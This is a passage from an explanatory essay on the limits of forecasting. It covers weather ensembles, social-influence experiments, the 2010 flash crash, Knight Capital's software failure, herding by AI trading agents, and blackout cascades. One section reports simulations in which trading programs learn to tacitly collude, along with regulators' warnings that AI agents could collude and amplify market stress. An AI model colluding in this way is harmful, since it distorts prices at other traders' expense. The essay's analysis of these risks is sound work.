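Suppose cardboard runs short in 30 per cent of weeks. A forecaster who always announces a 30 per cent risk gets an average Brier score of 0.21. One who can sort the weeks into two equal groups, with risks of 10 per cent and 50 per cent, scores (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. A perfect forecaster would score zero. Better information lowers the score, and if it stops falling at 0.15 however much information the analyst adds, an intrinsic limit is one possible reason. For quantities such as prices, the continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold.

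An ensemble is overconfident if its runs vary too little. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, examined the European Centre's 50-member ensemble for 2022. At short lead times, its forecasts of air temperature near the ground varied only 65 to 70 per cent as much as they should have, given the size of their errors. The analyst's ensemble would be overconfident in the same way if all 50 runs shared one wrong assumption about the rivals.

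### When is an average steadier?

An average is steadier than its parts because their deviations partly cancel. Suppose each of n agents has weekly costs with a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two agents' costs is ρ. The standard deviation of their average cost is then

σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ).

If σ is 10 per cent and the fifty purchasing agents vary independently, their average varies by only 1.4 per cent. If ρ is 0.5, perhaps because the agents share a model, their average varies by 7.1 per cent, whether there are fifty of them or 5,000. Correlated responses thus remove much of the advantage of forecasting averages. Averages are also unsteady when a few very large events dominate the total, as can happen with blackout sizes.

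Averages, too, can be forecast only so far ahead. Lorenz pointed out that averaging can't turn an irregular series into a regular one. For example, annual averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten.

### One market, eight histories

A simulated ensemble can be wrong because its model is wrong. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by rerunning a market with real people. Their study, the song experiment from Sunstein's lecture, consisted of two experiments between October 2004 and March 2005, with 14,341 participants in all. In each, a fifth of the participants, not half, chose songs without seeing others' choices. The rest were split among eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people, each with its own download counts starting at zero. The first experiment showed the songs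 in random positions, and the second ranked them by downloads, which made others' choices much more conspicuous.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the people who chose alone. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in each song's market share across all 28 pairs of worlds. Part of any difference arises because different people took part, so as a baseline they split the people who had chosen alone into random halves, again of about 700 each, and compared those. The worlds differed from each other more than the halves did, and they differed more in the second experiment than in the first.

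A song's quality limited its success but did not determine it. Songs of middling quality had the least predictable ranks, but market share was hardest to predict for the best songs, because a hit's share can be so large.

When events happen only once, we can't tell whether a forecast failed because of a missing fact or because of chance, but with reruns we can. The songs and the pool of visitors were the same in all eight worlds, so a forecast based on facts about them would have to be the same for each world. If a song gets 2 per cent of downloads in one world and 10 per cent in another, that forecast must be wrong by at least 4 percentage points in one of them, and further research on the songs or on teenagers' tastes would not reduce that minimum error.

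The unpredictability that Salganik and colleagues call inherent depends on what the forecaster knows. Each world had different participants, who arrived in a different order, and Laplace's intellect could have taken that into account. The experiment establishes a limit on prediction for someone who knows the songs and the population but not who will arrive when. A firm about to release agents is in much the same position. With software agents, an experimenter could use the same agents in every world and change only the order in which their messages arrive.

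*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' apparent popularity so that unpopular songs looked like hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. A published ranking can therefore act as a forecast that influences its own outcome, even when it is wrong.

### Predicting what spreads online

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) combined real data with a simulation, because nobody can rerun Twitter. Using data on 852 million tweets from February 2015, they tried to predict how many retweets a link would get from only what was known before someone posted it. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

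Facts about a tweet's content gave an R² below 0.05. Adding basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised it to almost 0.2. Adding the user's past success raised it to 0.42, or to 0.48 for tweets with complete data, and further information hardly helped. This plateau could indicate a limit on prediction, or only that the researchers were adding the wrong information.

They therefore simulated posts spreading through a network of 7 million accounts, running each combination of starting account and contagiousness 1,000 times. When all posts were equally contagious, a forecaster who knew the starting account and the contagiousness exactly could reach an R² of about 0.93. When contagiousness varied by just 15 per cent between posts, the maximum R² fell to 0.60, probably because outcomes vary much more for the more contagious posts. Errors in the forecaster's knowledge also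 reduced accuracy. In one set of runs, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error in the estimate of contagiousness rose from 20 to 30 per cent.

However, the ceiling of 0.60 comes from a simulation, not from measurements of Twitter. Martin and colleagues used random numbers to decide who passed a post on, which assumes that nobody could foresee those decisions. Someone who knew which followers were awake might make better predictions.

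An earlier model by Eytan Bakshy and colleagues shows how much easier it is to predict averages than individual outcomes. The model explained only about a third of the variation in retweets between individual posts, but on average its predictions matched the actual numbers almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.98.

### What if the past doesn't cover the new conditions?

Statistical forecasts rely on a record of similar conditions. Lorenz warned that a rule that fits the data well may fail outside the range of that data. For instance, some climate models of his time used the Earth's temperature to estimate how much sunlight it reflects. All the standard measurements behind such rules came from a warm period, so the rules might not hold in an ice age.

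AI weather models are a good test of this problem because they learn from only about 40 years of data. In 2025, Qiang Sun and colleagues retrained one on data that excluded the strongest tropical cyclones, and it failed to forecast storms of that strength. When they removed such storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there with some skill. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that these models can learn from similar events in other regions, which in effect gives them more data.

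In 2026, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported that three AI weather models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, underestimated how often local records for heat, cold and wind would be broken, and by how much. Their errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken, and a physics-based model did better.

Two studies from October 2026 dispute that this shows the three AI models cannot go beyond past data. Each model gives a single forecast and was trained to keep its average error small, which pulls the forecast towards the middle of the possible outcomes. Suppose a town is equally likely to reach 38 or 42 °C. A model that minimises squared error, as GraphCast does, should forecast the average, 40. Judged only on the days that reach 42, that forecast is two degrees too low, even though it was the best possible forecast of the average.

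AI ensembles avoid this problem, and they did well in two comparisons with the European Centre's ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that 39 to 45 per cent of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every run in the European ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for Google's WeatherNext 2. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) found that four AI ensembles all scored better than the European one on heat and cold records at every lead time from two to ten days, but the results for wind were mixed.

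There is little evidence about the most extreme events. Only 28 cases in the study by Van Velthoven and colleagues exceeded a heat record by more than two standard deviations, and at two days' lead most of the gain at that level came from giving less probability to records that didn't happen. On those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's error was 18 per cent larger than the European ensemble's. Rankings also depend on the score used, as *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found, and on the dataset used to check the forecasts. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record-breaking cases for 2022 in one standard dataset and 795,818 in another, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

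Weather that breaks a local record may still resemble weather from elsewhere in a model's training data. Models fail most clearly when the training data contain nothing comparable from anywhere. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether AI models can forecast cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record.

Deploying many agents can put a market in that harder position. If agents place 2 per cent of orders today and 60 per cent next year, no past year resembles next year, and the deployment causes the change. Data from the small trial may mislead. In the forecasting funds example, a single fund's predictions settled down, but with fourteen funds, behaviour was irregular and never settled. Data from another market that adopted agents earlier could help, as data from other ocean basins helped the weather model, provided that its agents and rules are similar to those in the market being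 forecast.

Climate scientists can model conditions outside the historical record because the equations of motion still apply there. Nobody has such equations for a market of agents. The nearest substitute is a simulation that runs the actual agents under the new conditions, but it can still misrepresent how customers and rivals behave.

### Warning signs before a sudden change

Some systems show signs of an approaching change even if that change has never happened before. As they approach a tipping point, the forces that restore their balance weaken, so they recover more slowly from small shocks. Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed this effect, known as critical slowing down, in *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (2009). In a 2012 laboratory test, Lei Dai and colleagues found that fluctuations in yeast populations grew larger and slower as the populations neared collapse.

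The road example behaves in the same way. With the original roads, traffic stops settling at about 190 travellers. Below that number, each day multiplies a small deviation from the equilibrium by

1 − N × ln(1/(1 − ε)) × b × (1 − b).

The last column of the results table compares the variance of the traffic under random daily shocks of constant size with what it would be if every shock vanished after a day.

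| Travellers | Deviation left after one day | Time to halve | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | under a day | 1 |
| 150 | 58% | about a day | 1.5 |
| 180 | 89% | 6 days | 5 |
| 188 | 98% | 4 weeks | 20 |

An analyst could notice this trend without knowing the formula, but she would have to know what to look for. Many early-warning methods check whether successive measurements become more alike, but here the deviation switches between positive and negative every day, so successive days become less alike.

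Other transitions give no such warning. A single large shock can push a system out of a state that was still recovering quickly from small ones. Conditions can also change too fast for recovery to slow down first. If the number of travellers jumps overnight from 150 to 300, shocks still halve in about a day right up to the jump. A new model that reaches every purchasing agent on the same morning could have the same effect. Alan Hastings and Derin Wysham showed in 2010 that some chaotic ecological models also switch regimes without the usual signals.

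False alarms are possible too, because bigger shocks also increase fluctuations. Even a correct warning doesn't show when the change will happen or what will follow.

### What forecasting contests show

Contests on real events give some idea of how much forecasting error still comes from ignorance. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in spring 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is small enough to be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a separate benchmark.

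The questions change each season, but that is unlikely to explain most of this improvement. Much of the bots' deficit in 2025 must have come from lacking knowledge or skill that people already had, so that part of the deficit was not evidence of an intrinsic limit.

Matching human forecasters doesn't show where the limit is, however. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, points out that forecasting has no absolute scale, since even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are easy. Contests can only rank forecasters against each other, so two forecasters with a Brier score of 0.17 are tied whether the best achievable score is 0.16 or 0.05.

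If the bots pull far ahead of the professionals, it will show that the professionals' errors came partly from ignorance. If both stop improving, they may have reached the limit of what can be predicted, or they may share a blind spot because they read the same news. Rerunning the same events could distinguish these explanations, but real events happen only once.

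## How far can the effects of trading agents be foreseen?

Financial markets keep unusually detailed records of one-off events. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, in what is known as the flash crash. Researchers later studied records of every trade in the market where the crash started, including the price, the time to the second and the accounts on both sides. The trading programs followed fixed rules and were far simpler than today's AI agents. But they reacted to each other, and researchers can use the records to work out what someone could have known beforehand.

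### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. According to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), traders had been nervous all day because of bad economic news from Europe, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. Bart Chilton was a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets.

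A mutual fund company then started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. The program's target was sales equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

The timeline below comes from the joint report by the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes most of it, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* adds the details for 2:41 to 2:45:27. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and resell very quickly and hold little at any time.

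| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling. |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3%. Traders who exploit price gaps between markets buy futures and sell shares, so shares fall too. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but add only about 200 to their holdings. |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the morning's level. The exchange pauses trading for five seconds. |
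| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover. |
| 2:40–3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price. |

The fund's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of trading volume, which created a feedback loop. Selling more when volume is high usually makes sense, because heavy trading tends to mean that plenty of people are willing to buy. But at 2:45 much of the volume came from high-frequency traders passing the same contracts back and forth. They traded 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, and their trading allowed the program to sell about 2,400 more. By then it had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

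Those traders could never have absorbed the whole sale. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded on the three days before the crash. On those days and the day of the crash, the 16 high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The slower market makers, who also earn money by buying from sellers and reselling to buyers, never held more than 1,500.

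The high-frequency traders also behaved much as usual. Kirilenko and colleagues measured, second by second, how these traders' buying and selling was related to price changes, and found the same relationship during the crash as on the three previous days, though for market makers it changed. An analyst could therefore have learned from calm days how the high-frequency traders would react and still not have foreseen the crash, because the size and speed of the selling they had to react to that afternoon were new.

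### Why the cause is still in dispute

The joint report treats the fund's sale as the trigger, while Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit". An early version of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011) found that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not start it. The later version reports that they sold about 2,000 contracts just before the pause, while prices fell further. It draws no causal conclusion from the link between prices and the traders' holdings, because each affects the other.

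Analysts disagree even about how the fund placed its orders. The data firm Nanex argued that the fund only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would have put less pressure on the price than selling immediately to existing bidders. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who studied the fund's trades, found that half of its orders were market orders, which execute immediately at the best available price.

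In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and said that this had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to such "spoofing" in 2016, though how much it mattered on 6 May remains contested. Kirilenko and colleagues could not have detected it in their data, which covered every completed trade in the market but left out cancelled orders, and so left out a possible cause of the crash.

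### What could anyone have known beforehand?

The vulnerability was foreseeable. Two years before the crash, Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang published a model that predicts a tendency for markets to crash without any bad news, but not when a crash will happen. In the model, being constantly ready to trade costs money, so market makers keep too little capacity to absorb a sudden excess of sell orders. When such an excess occurs, prices have to fall far enough to attract other buyers.

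A regulator could have made a more specific prediction in April 2010. Ordinary trading records would have shown them how few contracts the intermediaries were willing to hold. Many small investors had also placed stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price falls to a set level, so one fall could set off many of these orders at once. On the day of the crash, anyone watching the market could see the buy orders thinning out.

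The day was harder to foresee because it depended on the fund's private plan. For outsiders this was a practical limit, since one phone call could have revealed the plan. But if the plan had become public, other traders would have acted on it, and trading that afternoon would have gone differently.

Even someone who knew the plan would have found it hard to predict how far the price would fall. Albert Kyle, one of Kirilenko's co-authors, and Anna Obizhaeva later used a formula based on the market's usual volume and volatility to estimate that a sale of this size should lower the price by less than 1 per cent. The E-mini fell by about 5 per cent. They suggest that the unusual speed of the sale may explain the difference. The extreme prices of individual shares also depended on the price levels of stop-loss orders and the last remaining bids, which no single firm could see.

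We don't know whether complete information would have been enough to foresee the crash. Nobody can rerun the afternoon with one order arriving a millisecond later to test whether the market's predictability had an intrinsic limit. There may have been a few hours' warning. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara found that an index of how one-sided trading was reached abnormal values that day, well before prices collapsed. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko replied that the index reached its record only after the crash and mostly reflected how heavy trading was.

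### Knight Capital: an ordinary error

Some trading disasters need no theory of interacting agents. Knight Capital, a broker responsible for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million because of a faulty software installation on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error back nine years:

- In 2003, Knight stopped using a routine called Power Peg but left it on its servers.
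- In 2005, Knight moved the function that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and did not check whether the routine still worked.
- In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers.
- On 1 August, customers' orders reached that server and switched Power Peg on. With nothing to tell it when an order was complete, it kept sending more orders to the market.

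In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight already had everything it needed to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the losses. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. The limit was worthless as a forecast of how large the account would get, but a few lines of code could have made it reliable by blocking orders that would exceed it.

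The two cases call for different tests. A check for mistakes would have caught Knight's error, but the fund's 2010 program would probably have passed because it followed its instructions. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system, has a similar concern about AI agents. It thinks they could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each one works as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

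Even Knight's error had effects that nobody could have listed in advance. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, and some other traders gained while others lost. Someone who had found the faulty server the night before could have predicted a large loss for Knight, but could hardly have predicted who would be on the other side of each trade. They could still have prevented all of these effects by fixing the server.

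### Why a good price forecast disappears

Share prices are hard to predict because traders act on predictions, a reason that has little to do with chaos. If traders learn that a price will rise tomorrow, they buy today, and the price rises today instead.

Suppose a company is waiting for a court ruling. Its shares will be worth €120 if it wins and €80 if it loses, and traders consider the two outcomes equally likely, so the price is €100. Then an AI model trained on past rulings shows that the company has a 90 per cent chance of winning. Traders who use the model buy until the price reaches 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 80 = €116. From there, the price has a 90 per cent chance of rising by €4 and a 10 per cent chance of falling by €36, so the average change is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 36 = 0.

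In general, if today's price is the best estimate of a share's value given everything traders know, then

E(tomorrow's price − today's price, given today's information) = 0,

where E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Only news can move such a price, and news is by definition what today's information doesn't contain. Paul Samuelson proved a version of this in 1965. The formula leaves out interest and the extra return that investors expect for taking risks.

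In the example, the forecast of the ruling got much better, but the expected price change was zero both before and after that improvement. A better price model becomes less useful as more traders adopt it, unlike a better weather model, which lets everyone who uses it forecast further ahead. A record of failed price forecasts is therefore poor evidence on whether unpredictability comes from ignorance or from intrinsic limits, because such forecasts would fail about as often even if traders were extremely well informed.

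David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured how fast such opportunities fade, using 97 characteristics that academic studies had found to predict share returns. After publication, the returns from trading on them were 58 per cent lower than in the original studies. Returns were already about 26 per cent lower between the end of a study's data and its publication, so chance patterns in the original data probably explain at most that much of the drop. Traders who had read the studies presumably caused much of the rest.

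The opportunities did not vanish completely. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that if prices already reflected all information, nobody would earn anything by collecting it, and people would stop. Some predictability therefore has to remain for collecting information to be profitable.

This limit applies to forecasts that many people know and can trade on. A trader who alone knew the ruling in advance could predict the price change very well. The limit is also weaker for goods that are expensive to store. Cardboard takes up a lot of space, so a regular price rise before Christmas could survive even if every buyer expected it. The limit also applies much more to the direction of price changes than to their size. Turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days, so traders can forecast volatility fairly well, just as everyone in the example knows that the price will jump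 when the court rules.

During the flash crash, many shares traded for minutes at prices that had nothing to do with their value, so the market was not pricing them efficiently. But the reasoning behind efficient pricing still rules out a widely believed forecast of the crash's timing. If traders had expected a collapse at 2:45, they would have sold in the morning.

### When many agents sell at once

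Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, gave a speech about AI agents, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), at a central bankers' conference in Portugal. According to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026), she worries less about agents acting irrationally than about all of them responding to a signal in the same way at the same time.

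A small model with invented numbers shows how such a response affects forecasts. A hundred agents manage people's savings, and each sells once the market has fallen by a certain percentage, its cut-off. Each agent's sale lowers the price by another 0.1 per cent of its original level, and nobody steps in to buy. The total fall, in per cent, is then

total fall = first fall + 10 × (share of agents that have sold).

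In one version, all the agents run on the same model and have a cut-off of 5 per cent. In the other, their cut-offs are spread evenly between 0 and 20 per cent. In this second version, the share of agents that have sold is the total percentage fall divided by 20, so the total fall is twice the first fall.

| First fall | Total fall, same cut-off | Total fall, varied cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | about 2% |
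| 3% | 3% | about 6% |
| 4.9% | 4.9% | about 10% |
| 5% | 15% | about 10% |
| 8% | 18% | about 16% |

After a first fall of 3 per cent, the varied agents do more damage than the identical ones, so variety doesn't always make the fall smaller. But varied agents are easier to forecast, because an analyst who sees small falls double on ordinary days can estimate the effect of a larger one. Identical agents give no sign of trouble until the fall reaches 5 per cent, so an analyst would learn nothing about them from years of calm trading. She could still find their common cut-off by testing one agent, if she knew the others were copies.

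The model predicts that shared cut-offs tend to make large falls sudden. It can't predict a particular fall, because the initial fall comes from outside the model. Each agent in the model can sell only once, so together the agents can add at most 10 percentage points to any fall.

That bound assumes that each sale lowers the price by 0.1 per cent, but the effect of a sale depends on how many buyers there are. In the flash crash, buy orders shrank to less than a hundredth of their level that morning. If fewer buyers in the model meant that each sale lowered the price by 0.2 per cent, even a small first fall would end with all the varied agents selling, and they would add 20 points to the fall instead of 10. A regulator who measures the effect of a sale on a calm day may therefore underestimate how much the agents could add to a fall when buyers are scarce.

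Correlated selling doesn't require AI. According to the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), many hedge funds trade government bonds with borrowed money and follow similar strategies in several countries. The Bank's market sources suggest that funds reducing these positions helped to push up interest rates on French government bonds. The effects on other markets were limited, which no one could have predicted just from knowing which strategies the funds shared.

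The Bank is running its own simulations. *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that Breeden told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the Bank was testing the risks from AI, after the committee had accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach. The tests focus on herding. In Project Logos, the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, let AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets. Rerunning such a market with small changes could show how often the agents cause a crash and which changes make crashes rarer, provided the simulated buyers are realistic.

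### Programs that learn to hold back

Trading agents could also distort prices without causing a crash. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated speculators that have better information than the rest of the market about what an asset is worth. Each speculator is a program using Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the network games. The programs can't send each other messages, and nobody instructs them to cooperate. After very many rounds, they trade less aggressively and make higher profits than they would if they were competing.

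A simplified version with two speculators shows what they gain. An asset currently costs €100, but only the speculators know it is worth €110. Each unit either of them buys raises the price by €1, and both pay the final price.

| Units bought by A and B | Final price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete: 3.33 and 3.33 | €106.67 | €11.11 | €11.11 |
| Both hold back: 2.5 and 2.5 | €105.00 | €12.50 | €12.50 |
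| A cheats: 3.75 and 2.5 | €106.25 | €14.06 | €9.38 |

Both agents earn more when they hold back than when they compete, but each could earn €1.56 more in a single round by cheating. If the other responds by competing for the next two rounds, the cheater loses €1.39 in each and ends up with less than if it had kept holding back. Everyone else is worse off when the two hold back, because the price then moves only half of the way to the true value instead of two thirds.

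Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways that programs come to hold back from aggressive trading. When there is little random trading by others, a program can tell from the price that its rival has bought too much, and it learns to respond with a spell of aggressive trading. When there is a lot of random trading, the programs hold back because of a flaw in how they learn. When an aggressive trade loses money by bad luck, the program gives it a low score and rarely tries it again. Because all the programs make this mistake, they all profit from it.

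With the second route, a regulator looking for signs that programs punish each other would find none, although prices would be distorted in much the same way. Testing one program alone wouldn't help either. In the simplified market, a single speculator does best by buying 5 units, but the regulator couldn't tell from this whether two speculators would buy 5 or 6.67 units between them.

This work also predicts a tendency, towards higher profits for the speculators and less informative prices, but not when real traders' programs will begin to behave this way. In the simplified market, two speculators can never earn more than €25 between them in a round, however well they coordinate. Calculating such a limit for a real market would require knowing the asset's true value, which everybody in the market is trying to find out.

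The results may not carry over to agents based on language models. Q-learning programs need a huge number of rounds under fixed market rules, and real markets rarely stay the same for that long. But a language model has been trained on text about cartels and might need no trial and error to collude. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned in November 2026 that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

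### How much trading do AI agents do?

So far, very few firms let AI agents trade on their own. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of UK financial firms, published their fourth survey on AI in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms took part and 105 of them answered the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105:

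- 80 per cent had deployed AI agents, mostly to support people's decisions;
- 46 per cent had agents that could carry out actions within preset rules;
- 22 per cent had agents that needed human approval only for certain actions;
- 2 per cent, or about two firms, had agents that could start and complete actions with little supervision.

No more than 9 per cent of the participating firms expected to use agents to execute trades, even within the following year. The firms described their own practices, and the regulators present the results as evidence about the participants, not the whole industry. But some of the largest traders are equally cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Financial Times article.

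This leaves forecasters with hardly any data on the effects of such agents. Data on the ordinary trading programs of past decades are an imperfect substitute. The high-frequency traders of 2010 reacted to a crash as they had to calm markets, but an agent based on a language model may read the news of a crash and change its plan. Data collected on these agents over the next year or two may also be a poor guide to their effects once they are common, as with any small trial.

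Human approval makes the effects of today's agents easier to foresee, because a person can stop a nonsensical order. Breeden doesn't expect this to last. She said relying on people to review everything agents do is "unlikely to be realistic", and that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, as Seers reported in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*.

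Some correlated responses could happen even if people made every trading decision. Three companies account for 79 per cent of the cloud and computing services that firms reported in the survey, and outside suppliers provide 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms consider most important. 凤凰网 points out that a faulty update from one supplier could cause several firms' trading systems to miscalculate risks at the same time. Nobody can predict when such an update will happen, but a regulator can find out in advance which firms it would affect. Many firms could say little about how it would affect them, because only 24 per cent reported a thorough understanding of the systems they buy, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. That part of the uncertainty comes from ignorance, and suppliers could remove much of it by letting customers inspect and test the systems.

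## How far can the effects of agents in power grids and computing networks be foreseen?

Power lines, unlike traders, don't react to forecasts, and engineers know the physical laws that govern them. Large blackouts still surprise grid operators, mainly because one failure can cause another in a chain that engineers call a cascade.

### How one failed line can black out a city

Suppose four power lines supply a city and share the load equally. A protective switch disconnects, or trips, each line when its load exceeds a limit, which is 100 megawatts (MW) for lines A and B, 155 MW for C and 200 MW for D. Then a falling tree disables line A.

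| City's demand | Load per line before | After A fails | After B trips | After C trips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 297 MW | 74 MW | 99 MW | – | – | lights stay on |
| 303 MW | 76 MW | 101 MW, B trips | 151.5 MW | – | lights stay on |
| 312 MW | 78 MW | 104 MW, B trips | 156 MW, C trips | 312 MW, D trips | whole city dark |

Demand rises by only 3 per cent between the last two rows, so an analyst who can forecast demand only to within 3 per cent can't always tell whether the city will lose two lines or all its power. An error that small matters only near a threshold. At a demand of 250 MW it would be harmless, because the lines would be far from their limits. Better meters would solve the problem, so this limit on prediction is practical.

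Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007) explain in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* that in real grids, a failed line can shift its load to lines far away and may expose hidden defects in protective switches. Each failure also weakens the grid, which makes the next one more likely.

One of their models replaces nearly all of this detail with a single number, m, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If m is below 1, a single failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − m) failures, including the first. The last column of the table, calculated from their formula, shows roughly the cascade size at which the chance of a larger cascade starts to drop steeply.

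| m | Average number of failures | Larger cascades become very rare above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 failures |
| 0.9 | 10 | 190 failures |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20,000 failures |

At m = 1, the chance of exactly r failures falls only as r^(−1.5), so cascades of every size occur. When m is above 1, a cascade often spreads until almost nothing is left to fail. Because m rises with the load on the grid, a modest increase in demand can make very large blackouts much more likely while most days look the same as before.

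### Frequencies without dates

In *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016) analysed blackout reports from 1984 to 2006. In the western grid, doubling a size threshold roughly halves the chance that a blackout exceeds it. The distribution of blackout sizes is therefore heavy-tailed, meaning that very large blackouts are rare but not negligible. The first two columns below give their estimates, and the other columns follow from those estimates.

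| Blackout larger than | Number in 200 years | Average interval | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | 441 | 5 months | 89% |
| 1,000 MW | 243 | 10 months | 70% |
| 5,000 MW | 45 | 4 years | 20% |
| 10,000 MW | 18 | 11 years | 9% |

If the probability of a blackout instead fell exponentially with its size, and the average size were still 1,500 MW, a blackout above 10,000 MW would happen about once in 250 years. One as large as the August 1996 blackout, which cut off 30,390 MW, would happen about once in 500 million years.

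The times between blackouts were consistent with random triggers whose frequency changes slowly, so a long gap does not make a large blackout more likely. After ten years without a blackout above 10,000 MW, the chance of one in the next year is still about 9 per cent. A hospital can use that figure to decide whether to buy a generator, but not to predict which night it will need extra staff.

This doesn't show that the dates of blackouts are unpredictable in principle. Carreras and colleagues looked for patterns in the record of past blackouts. Someone who also knew the current weather, the demand for power and which equipment was broken could tell that some days are riskier than others.

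The frequencies are uncertain too. An average interval of 11 years implies only about two such blackouts in the 22 years of data. If they occur at random, the true interval could be anywhere from 3 to 90 years. The smaller blackouts help narrow this range only if the same curve holds for the largest ones. Average sizes are even less reliable. The average size of one year's blackouts comes within 500 MW of the long-run average only 15 per cent of the time, and a ten-year average does so only slightly more than half the time.

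Researchers also disagree about the cause of the heavy tail. Dobson and colleagues suggest that grids keep drifting back to the point where m is close to 1. When blackouts are rare, growing demand and pressure to save money use up spare capacity. After a large blackout, engineers add some back. Physicists call this self-organised criticality, and their standard example is a sandpile that grows until it is just steep enough for avalanches of every size. *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) found that 15 years of blackouts and a simulated sandpile had similar statistics.

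Other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) traces it to the sizes of cities, which also have a heavy-tailed distribution. Some models produce blackouts of every size, while others produce only very small or very large ones. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues show in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) that the result depends on details such as how much overload a line tolerates. Weron and Simonsen argued in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* that the times between blackouts do not fit self-organised criticality. Carreras and colleagues replied in 2016 that the timing of triggers does not show whether a grid is in a critical state.

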